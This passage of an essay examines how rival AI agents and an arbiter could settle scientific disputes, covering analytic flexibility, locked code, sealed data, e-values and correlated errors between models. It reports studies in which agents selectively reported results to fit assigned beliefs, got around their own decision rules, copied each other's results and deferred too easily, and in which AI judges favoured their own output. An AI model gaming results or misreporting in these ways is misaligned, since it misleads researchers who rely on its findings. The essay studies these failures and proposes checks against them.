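Finally, a revised model should get credit only for its performance on data its agent had not seen when revising it. Auto-Psych did not always meet this condition. For the coin flips, Prystawski and colleagues used the same choices to fit the models and to estimate how accurately they would predict new data. But they tested their models of how listeners interpret ambiguous words on a preregistered follow-up experiment, which is stronger evidence.

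Testing a strong pattern takes little fresh data. The shelter rule gains about 0.39 bits on the bare rule with each new seedling, so about nine seedlings should be enough for a likelihood ratio of 10. If shelter raised the chance of survival only to 55 per cent, and exposure lowered it to 45, a correct rule would need about 460 seedlings to reach the same ratio. An agent that revises its model after every batch could use up a whole field of seedlings testing a small effect.

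### A Proposer and a Challenger

No published experiment appears to have set an agent that maximises coherence against one that maximises data fit. The closest proposal is *Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. It argues that current AI agents are optimised for consensus and coherence, and so tend to reinforce whatever scientists already believe. It recommends that a Proposer that seeks consensus argue at length with a Challenger that seeks falsification.

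The paper illustrates this with a simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease. Disagreement led the agents to raise the hypothesis that an infection contributes to the disease, a hypothesis the paper says ordinary consensus-seeking agents ignore. Raising a neglected hypothesis is useful, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true, and some human researchers already supported this one.

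The Proposer resembles a coherence-seeking agent, at least where coherence means agreement with accepted theory. The Challenger would attack the student's polynomial as readily as the textbook law, whereas an agent that maximises data fit would defend the polynomial. The paper also proposes preserving conflicts that can't be resolved, while an agreed test is meant to settle as much as possible.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, also from ICLR, warns that neither a fluent explanation nor a significant result on one dataset amounts to verification. A coherence-seeking agent would produce roughly the first, and a fit-seeking agent roughly the second, if nobody tested them further.

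Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They would generate data from a known law, as Chandramouli and colleagues did, and compare three pairs of agents with the same budget: one coherence-seeking and one fit-seeking, two fit-seeking, and two with no assigned objective beyond the public score. They would count how often each pair recovered the law and score the final models on new data from both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The comparison of adversarial and neutral agents in AutoCog had only three runs of each kind for each strategy. Researchers would need about 40 runs for each pair to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50 to 80 per cent.

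## Can an agreed test hold when re-analysis costs almost nothing?

An agreed test can still settle a dispute when an agent can run a new analysis for less than two cents, but only if both sides fix the analysis and the decision rule before either has seen the data. If the data already exist, either agent may have tried hundreds of analyses before accepting the test as fair.

### One dataset, many answers

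Analytic flexibility is the freedom to analyse the same data in several defensible ways. A researcher using a survey to study whether diet affects mood has to choose whom to include, which other differences between people to adjust for (the covariates), and how to define the outcome. Four reasonable options for each choice give 64 possible analyses.

Suppose diet has no effect. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent analyses at the 5 per cent level is

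1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Analyses of one dataset usually overlap, which lowers this figure by an amount that is hard to calculate. But an agent can run more than 20 analyses, and with 100 independent ones the chance is over 99 per cent.

Researchers with no side to defend also reach different conclusions from the same data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature*, 457 researchers re-analysed the data behind 100 published claims, with at least five researchers per claim. Of their 504 re-analyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Only 34 of the claims had the support of everyone who re-analysed them.

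Their estimates of effect sizes varied more. Only 34 per cent came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 per cent within 0.20. The re-analysts unanimously supported 47 per cent of claims from experiments and 27 per cent of those from observational studies. Rivals who can choose between an experiment and a survey therefore have a reason to prefer the experiment.

### What agents do with the freedom

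Studies like this used to be rare because they took so much work. One in finance needed about 27 person-years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated its design with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558.

AI agents with opposed beliefs can use their freedom to choose among models to reach opposed conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per agent.

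The reported results followed the assigned beliefs. The two sides' estimates were nearly identical at first, diverged as each side decided what to try next, and diverged further when each chose what to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any relationship. An AI reviewer that read summaries of the analyses found no major error in 86 per cent of them.

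Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question with newer AI models and found that a stated belief barely changed the estimates. They averaged across all the statistical models each agent ran, while Miao and colleagues also examined the one result each agent chose to report. This may explain part of the difference between their findings.

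A direct instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code. When the researchers told it to select results that fitted the hypothesis, it declared support in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. Yet the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19 to 26 per cent. Given the same instruction, Codex declared support in 5 runs, up from 3.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules, since 12 of the 20 plans did not say what would count as support. But missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation, because by their own counts at least six of the eight runs that stated a rule also declared support, compared with none of the 11 that stated one under neutral instructions. An agent that writes and applies its own rule can evidently get around it. In a joint test, both sides should write the rule and the arbiter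 should apply it.

### Vitamin D and depression

A small demonstration shows how much can depend on the rule. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Dionizije Fa and Marko Culjak gave two agents the same 2017–2018 US health survey, which measured depression symptoms on a scale from 0 to 27. They asked agent A for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms, and agent B for evidence of no association.

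Agent A reported its result per 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (nmol/L) and agent B per 1 nmol/L, which makes B's numbers ten times smaller for the same effect. The table gives both results per 10 nmol/L.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95 per cent interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| Verdict | More vitamin D, fewer symptoms | No association |

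Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions. The verdicts do conflict, but B's analysis is less precise and its interval contains A's estimate, so it is consistent with the association A found. That association is also tiny, since a difference of 50 nmol/L would correspond to less than a quarter of a point on the scale.

The prompts also assigned the agents their different methods. A was to use survey weights, which make the sample represent the population, and to adjust for income, education, smoking and other factors. B was to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. Each agent could also try one more analysis if the first gave an unwelcome result. The experiments by Miao and colleagues are therefore better evidence that agents arrive at different methods without being told to.

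An agreed decision rule could have prevented the conflict. If the two sides had decided beforehand that an association smaller than 0.1 points per 10 nmol/L was too small to matter, both analyses would have favoured B, because both intervals lie entirely inside that limit. With a limit of 0.02, A's analysis would have favoured A, because its whole interval lies beyond the limit, and B's would have favoured neither. The two analyses would not have supported opposite sides under either limit. But an agent that chose the limit after seeing the results could choose the one that favoured its own side.

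### Locking the analysis code

The most direct remedy is for both sides to approve the analysis program and for the arbiter to run it once. They should test the program on invented data first, because locking the code also locks in any mistakes it contains. In Gao and Xiao's system for re-analysing published papers, one agent lists the possible analyses, and another chooses the valid ones and the significance test before any estimate exists. A third agent writes the code and a fourth checks it. Across ten papers, the checking agents recorded five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test.

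Locking stops an agent from choosing an analysis because of its result, but the locked analysis is still one of many defensible ones. The Nature study's researchers expect preregistration to reduce exaggerated findings but to have little effect on how much defensible analyses differ. Unforeseen changes to the plan also remain a problem, as Rubin argued.

Locking achieves even less if an agent has already explored the data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address this problem in studies that use a language model to measure something, such as whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. In these studies, a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the model gives the desired answer. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the prompt and the analysis, then using the first suitable model released afterwards.

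They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next about 73 per cent of the time. In a preregistered trial with a model that did not exist when they registered the trial, six of seven false effects disappeared. This is useful protection, but more than a quarter of the false effects in the larger comparison survived. The method also works only when a language model produces the measurements. In the vitamin D dispute, the equivalent would be to wait for a new round of the survey.

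Experiments on AI agents are just as easy to rerun. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for preregistering them, which would suit a comparison between coherence-seeking and fit-seeking agents.

### Sealing the held-out data

The arbiter can also keep some data where neither agent can access it. A promise not to look is not enough, since agents in Gao and Xiao's trial runs found and copied one another's results until the researchers isolated the agents.

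Sealed data become a weaker test each time an agent receives a score on them, because an agent that revises its model after each score gradually fits it to those data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) warns that repeated search on the same outcomes produces false positives, and lists existing remedies, such as using one part of the data to choose an analysis and another to estimate the effect.

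*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling agents only whether they passed each test, and dividing a fixed error budget among all the sequences of answers they might receive. Each test's share shrinks quickly as an agent takes more tests. An agent that takes ten tests, choosing each one after learning whether it passed the last, could face any of 1,023 tests. Dividing a 5 per cent budget equally among them would allow each an error rate of about 0.005 per cent.

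Because rival agents are trying to defeat each other, the safest arrangement is to open the sealed data once, after both have submitted their final models. Such strictness may be excessive in ordinary work. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) builds on studies in which researchers reused benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts, but those researchers were not all trying to defeat a particular opponent.

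Sealing half of a dataset can't correct a fault that affects all of it. If a survey missed people who were too depressed to take part, they are missing from the sealed half too.

### Reporting every analysis

Agents can record everything they try, which people seldom do. A reader can then see whether a reported result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an m-value, which is the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as extreme in the same direction, doubled to allow for both directions. If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 15/1,000, or 0.03.

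Miao and colleagues used about $100 worth of agent runs to judge results that human teams had reported on immigration and welfare. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same range as the agents, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5 per cent overall and 40 per cent among statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. That may not explain all of the excess, because about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had never tried.

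An unusual analysis may be the correct one. If 900 of 1,000 analyses ignore the same source of bias, the 100 that deal with it will look extreme. The log shows how much the answer depends on the method, but not which method is right. The log also has to be complete, so the agents must work only on a system that the arbiter controls.

Complete logs help an auditor. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), an AI auditor read the full transcripts of almost 5,000 runs. It rejected 57 per cent of those by agents strongly encouraged to search for support and 23 per cent of those by neutral agents. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the reviewer saw only summaries, and the pass rates of opposing sides did not differ significantly. The comparison is rough because the agents in that study were not told to look for a particular result. The transcript audit also narrowed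 the gap between eager and sceptical agents but did not close it.

Letting the agents discuss their results afterwards is no substitute for an agreed test. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other agents left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced the spread, but mostly because the agents copied them. On one question, 87 per cent of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

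### Keeping score with e-values

Rivals may want to run several studies and stop once the answer is clear. With ordinary significance tests, checking the result after each study raises the false-alarm rate, but e-values avoid this problem.

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as the payout from a $1 bet against the hypothesis, at odds that offer no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. An e-value of 4 means the dollar has become $4.

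A likelihood ratio is one example. With theories A and B from the earlier example (0.8 and 0.3), a bet against B pays 8/3 when the effect appears and 2/7 when it does not. If B is true, the expected payout is

0.3 × 8/3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 1

The gambler can stake the whole payout on the next study. Suppose three studies, each with new data, give e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12. The dollar becomes $4, then $2, then $24:

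4 × 0.5 × 12 = 24

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the running total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so a total of 24 is enough to reject the hypothesis. The two sides can stop whenever they like, as long as they set the terms of each bet before seeing the data that decide it.

An agent can't drop the 0.5 to raise the total to 48. It also can't multiply e-values from repeated analyses of one dataset, because that would mean betting on data it has already seen. It can average them if both sides fixed the list of analyses in advance, since the average also has an expected value of at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. If one of 20 analyses gives 12 and the other 19 give 0.5, the average is about 1.08, so one lucky analysis gives very little evidence against the hypothesis.

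Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that applies this method to hypotheses written in ordinary language. One agent designs a test after seeing how the available databases are organised, but not the data in them. A checker discards irrelevant tests. A second agent runs the others and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value. The published example fits the formula

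e = 1/(2√p)

The hypothesis in that example was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which converts to an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3. The third produced no result, which the system seems to have counted as another e-value of 0.5. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047 and an e-value of 23. The product of the four e-values was 30.8, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10 per cent error rate.

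This conversion weakens the evidence considerably. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20.

In trials on shuffled data, where no hypothesis was true, POPPER wrongly accepted between 8 and 10 per cent of hypotheses, close to its 10 per cent limit. When Huang and colleagues replaced e-values with an older way of combining p-values, the figure rose to between 17 and 31 per cent.

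### What e-values cannot fix

The guarantee assumes that every test bears on the hypothesis and that every p-value is valid. Without the relevance checker, POPPER's error rate reached 34 per cent on one set of hypotheses. The most common cause of failure was an agent misinterpreting a p-value. These trials used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but an arbiter would still have to check for them.

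Confounding is a more basic problem. Suppose illness makes people depressed and also keeps them indoors, which lowers their vitamin D. Bets against "no association" would then tend to win, and the total would keep growing as more data came in. The association would be real, but it would not show that vitamin D protects against depression. POPPER's low error rates don't address this, because they were measured on shuffled data, and shuffling removes confounded associations along with all the others.

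Testing the hypothesis that an association is exactly zero also causes trouble, because that is rarely plausible in a large survey, and with enough data even a trivial association will pass the threshold. A low total does not show that the hypothesis is true, since, as Chugg and colleagues point out, a gambler who never risks the dollar will always have an e-value of 1. To win the vitamin D dispute, Agent B would have to place its own bets against the claim that the association is larger than the agreed limit, rather than just wait for A's bets to fail.

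Work in 2026 extended e-values to new uses without removing these limits. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to audits where the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER has only re-analysed existing databases, and argue that agents should also design new experiments. For vitamin D, that would mean giving supplements to randomly chosen people and comparing their depression scores with everyone else's.

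## What is missed when both rivals run on the same AI model?

Locked code and sealed data stop an agent from manipulating an agreed test, but they don't help if both agents overlook the same flaw in it. Suppose the student's stopwatch runs 2 per cent slow. The two-metre pendulum takes 2.84 seconds to swing, but the watch shows 2.78. The difference exceeds the 0.05-second margin, so the textbook law fails a test it should have passed. Either agent could have prevented this by asking the student to check the watch. But if both run on the same AI model, and that model tends to accept recorded measurements without checking them, neither will ask.

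When two agents run on the same model, telling one to seek coherence and the other to seek data fit changes what each argues for, but they still learned from the same texts, try the same methods first and lack the same facts. This would also be true of the Proposer and Challenger if one model played both, and it is true of AutoCog, whose rivals shared a model and any leaning that model had towards familiar theories.

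### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each agent misses 20 per cent of the flaws in a test. If their errors are independent, both miss the same flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the agents always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is

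0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136

so both agents miss 13.6 per cent of flaws, more than three times as many. When one agent misses a flaw, the other now misses it 68 per cent of the time instead of 20.

A more independent critic is not always a better one. Suppose two agents each miss 20 per cent of flaws, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the second agent were replaced by one from another company, the correlation might fall to 0.4, but if the new agent missed 35 per cent of flaws, 14.6 per cent would get past both. Keeping the correlation at 0.6 and halving both miss rates to 10 per cent would reduce the share that gets past both to 6.4 per cent.

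### How correlated are the errors?

Giving agents opposed instructions makes them somewhat more independent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured errors in debates where one model played several characters. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the domain expert's, but only 0.52 with the sceptic's. The correlation between advocate and sceptic varied from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another, where the sceptic was almost useless as a check.

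Frequent disagreement does not prove independence either. *MABPD* (2026), which describes a system that looks for bias in articles, reports that the system's three main agents disagreed about 38 per cent of articles before any debate, although all three ran on one model. The paper takes this as evidence that the agents were not just echoing the model. But any errors that all three shared would be among the other 62 per cent, on which they agreed.

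Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models.

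Newer models also make correlated errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mixture of benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between companies was 0.39, and the highest, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two agents from rival companies could therefore have the correlation of 0.6 assumed above. However, Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority view of 100 people as an error, and some of these answers may have been reasonable readings that the models shared.

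Kohli also calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. The nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, and read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. Much of that share depends on how accurate each model is, and choosing models from different families does not make either one more accurate.

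The table shows what these correlations would mean for two agents that each miss 20 per cent of flaws. The studies used different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Pair | Correlation | Flaws both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model as advocate and domain expert (*More Debate, Same Evidence*) | 0.86 | 17.8% |
| One model as advocate and sceptic (*More Debate, Same Evidence*) | 0.52 | 12.3% |
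| Two models from one company (Chen) | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| Models from different companies (Chen) | 0.46 | 11.4% |
| Models from different companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Models from different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 8.2% |

Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to reveal flaws that every available model would miss. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17. A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted seven or eight. Seventeen is a small count, and mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the failures. But Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so an arbiter can't use them to rule out a flaw that all the models miss.

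### Models that favour their own work

An arbiter that shares a model with the rivals has the same blind spots, and may also prefer the model's own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a 2024 study found that leading models could recognise their own output and favoured it, and that the better they recognised it, the more they favoured it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. Later studies tried to separate the two. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were equally predictable to the judge, to control for a preference for familiar text. The bias ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one.

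Goel and colleagues showed that the bias extends to similar models. They had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Shared mistakes could explain this without any preference for similar models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark it as correct.

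If both rivals and the arbiter run on one model, any preference the model has for its own writing should help the two sides about equally. This bias is more dangerous when one rival is a person or a different model, because the arbiter could then favour the side that shares its model without either side noticing.

### Do separately trained networks reach the same theory?

Neural networks can arrive at the same theory without communicating, and that theory can later fail. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to predict the motion of simple physical systems. The networks differed only in their random starting values, and each could build its theory from 172 mathematical terms.

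When trained on only one system, the networks used very different mixtures of terms. One trained only on a weight on a spring used 42 terms where one would have been enough. But many of these mixtures were equivalent. More than 90 per cent of the networks trained on the spring or a pendulum had learned something close to a Hamiltonian theory, which is built on the sum of kinetic and potential energy.

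Fu and colleagues then added gravitational orbits and other harder systems. The networks needed fewer terms, and most shifted towards a Lagrangian theory, which is built on the difference between kinetic and potential energy. Both theories are correct, but the Hamiltonian one needs a different description of the motion from the one the networks received. Some networks that had predicted the earlier systems well failed when a new one was added.

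These networks were not language models, and their shared design limited the theories they could form. The result is still relevant to rival agents, because nine in ten networks had arrived at the same theory, and it did not extend to the harder cases. Adding a new physical system revealed this, which another network of the same kind would not have done. Likewise, timing a longer pendulum would give the student a better check than using a second agent with the same ten timings.

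### Conceding too little and too much

Human rivals have reputations at stake and tend to concede too little. None of the 29 people surveyed by Isch and colleagues said the results had favoured their opponent. An AI agent has no career to protect and defends a theory only because it was prompted to, so it may concede too easily.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three agents that debated a question with three that reconsidered it alone. After twelve rounds, the three debaters together were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, so their agreement carried little more information than one agent's answer. The three that worked alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. By Kohli's formula, the debaters' errors had a correlation of at least 0.9.

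Some agents fail to keep to an assigned role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents debated proposals for a constitution, and the agent assigned to act as an adversary agreed with everyone in two of the six model families. In *MABPD*, the agent responsible for checking the others deferred to a confident but wrong agent in 11 of 100 debates that the developers examined.

Other agents rarely change their chosen answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents did so in only 4 to 5 per cent of turns, whether or not they came from the same model family. It used 50 opinion-survey questions, which have no correct answers, so agents may have had less reason to change theirs. An organiser can't assume that agents will be stubborn or compliant, and should test them on the kind of dispute they will face.

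Locked predictions limit the damage when an agent gives in to its rival. But an agent can also drop a good objection to the design before either side locks its predictions. The arbiter should therefore collect each side's objections before the agents see each other's.

An agent told to defend its theory no matter what poses the opposite problem. Kahneman and Treisman took a few minutes to find an assumption that would rescue a theory. An agent could write 50 in that time, without tiring or feeling embarrassed. If all 50 are bad, and the arbiter wrongly accepts each with an independent 5 per cent chance, it has a 92 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

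The 2001 protocol's limit of one further experiment per side therefore matters more for agents than for people. Each agent should have to choose one explanation and test it, without first trying out the others on the arbiter.

The organiser can also test a concession in a way that is impossible with people, by erasing the agents' memories, swapping their theories and running the dispute again. The concession probably reflects the evidence if the same theory loses whichever agent defends it, but probably doesn't if the same agent concedes both times.

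### Choosing a different critic

Earlier studies give some support to mixing models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews a study in which debate among copies of one model was ineffective and adding other models produced the largest gain. In another, a team did better when a stronger model checked a weaker one's plan, but worse when the two swapped roles.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by the same model and by different models on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But on the 29 pieces that allowed a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. GPT-5.4 may therefore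 have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. The comparison also used one of the more favourable pairs of runs, and Song did not check by hand whether the scoring program had matched the reviewers' comments to the right errors.

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) studied criticism more closely but did not test a critic from a different model family from the actor's. In its system, SCALAR, an actor attempts a problem, a critic comments on each attempt and a judge scores it. The paper tested SCALAR on three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. When DeepSeek-R1 70B played both actor and critic, its average score rose from 67 to 81 out of 100. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the actor and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the critic, gentler criticism produced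 higher scores than strict or adversarial criticism. Harsh criticism was not reliably best in any pairing.

Unlike opponents in a real dispute, SCALAR's critics could see the correct solution. Yet only 42 per cent of the DeepSeek dialogues on the hardest problem reached an acceptable answer. An agent may fail to repair a model even when its critic can identify the error.

Human adversaries should be more independent of each other than AI models are. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. That estimate draws each person's answer at random from the pooled human answers, so it ignores habits that colleagues share and probably overstates people's independence. Still, a physicist who has used a cheap stopwatch knows something about it that may not be in a model's training data. People are slow, so an organiser could ask them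 only to look for flaws in the design and leave the rest to agents.

An arbiter from outside both rivals' model families would avoid the most obvious favouritism, but it still needs checking. On SCALAR's hardest problem, Claude Sonnet passed about 1 per cent of Claude Haiku's dialogues, while QwQ, a model from a different company, passed 31 per cent of the same dialogues. Self-preference would have made Sonnet the more lenient of the two. An organiser with only one of these verdicts would not know how far to trust it, so the arbiter should first mark some solutions of known quality. A human arbiter may also learn more from the rivals' arguments, a difference that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title.

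Agents that must share an AI model can still work from different material. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving them different information or tools, though it did not test this. For the pendulum, one agent could read the stopwatch's manual while the other reads about air resistance. To keep the test fair, both should receive all the material before they lock their predictions. The agents can also write their scientific models in different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had AI models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. Using two languages instead of one reduced the rate at which wrong translations were wrong in the same way, from 25 to 22 per cent on one benchmark and from 10 to 6 per cent on another.

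### Planting errors to measure what the rivals miss

None of these remedies measures how many flaws remain. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. The arbiter asks each agent separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

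A more direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the agents find. The arbiter could hide faults, such as a slow stopwatch and a mislabelled column, in a copy of the test plan, give the copy to both agents, and then return to the real plan. If together they find 12 of 20 faults, their joint detection rate is about 60 per cent, although with so few faults it could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent.

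Song's figures show why the arbiter should not rely on the overlap between two reviews instead. Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were the same. If their errors were independent, Claude's share of the errors that GPT-5.4 had found, 35 out of 64, would be a fair estimate of its overall detection rate. The total would then be about

56 × 64 / 35 = 102

and the two reviewers, having found 85 different errors, would seem to have missed only 17. In fact there were 150, and they had missed 65. Both tended to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, which made the overlap look reassuring.

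Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. According to Song's logs, Claude both wrote the documents and planted the errors. A model may be unable to invent the kinds of error that it can't detect, so a detection rate based on errors it planted could be too high. People could plant the errors instead, or copy them from corrections to published papers. The arbiter should also report the rate for each kind of error. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58 per cent of the factual errors but only 21 per cent of the cases where something necessary was missing. Failing to check the student's stopwatch would be an omission of that kind.

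## What can be done when no experiment separates the two models?

Even a flawless agreed test cannot decide between two models that predict the same result. The models may make identical predictions in every experiment anyone could run, or their predictions may differ in ways nobody can measure yet. The two sides may also accept all the same facts but disagree about a concept or a value. Each situation calls for a different response.

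### Models that predict the same thing

Physicists can describe a pendulum in a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian version, the two kinds of theory that the networks of Fu and colleagues learned. Each version has its own rule for deriving an equation of motion, and both rules give

angular acceleration = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical. Both versions therefore predict 2.84 seconds for the student's two-metre pendulum, and they agree about every other pendulum too. If two agents each defended one version, the likelihood ratio would be 1 whatever the watch showed. The expected information gain of any experiment would be zero.

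Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning the evidence is not enough to determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle that, but no observation could settle whether Newton's universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed, because his physics predicts the same events either way.

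Examining the models more closely can resolve some of these disputes. The two versions of the pendulum are arguably one theory in two notations, since mathematicians can translate between them. As Fu and colleagues recall, physicists briefly seemed to have two separate quantum theories in early 1926, until Schrödinger showed that they were equivalent. AI agents could look for such a translation before they argue, and a proof checker could verify it. The dispute over Newton's drifting universe is even easier to resolve, because both sides can drop the claim about drift without losing any predictions.

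Gravity is a harder case. Physicists can rewrite Newton's theory so that gravity is a curvature of spacetime rather than a force, without changing what it predicts. The two versions disagree about what exists. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that evidence can still favour one of two such theories if that theory follows from a wider one with independent support. General relativity also treats gravity as curvature, and it explained Mercury's orbit, so the curved version has some indirect support. But that support came from testing general relativity, and a joint test of the two versions of Newton's theory could not have provided it.

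### Predictions that nobody can measure yet

Laudan and Leplin also pointed out that experiments may later separate two theories that they can't separate now, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions change. In the seventeenth century, the particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. In 1850, Foucault built an apparatus that could compare the two speeds.

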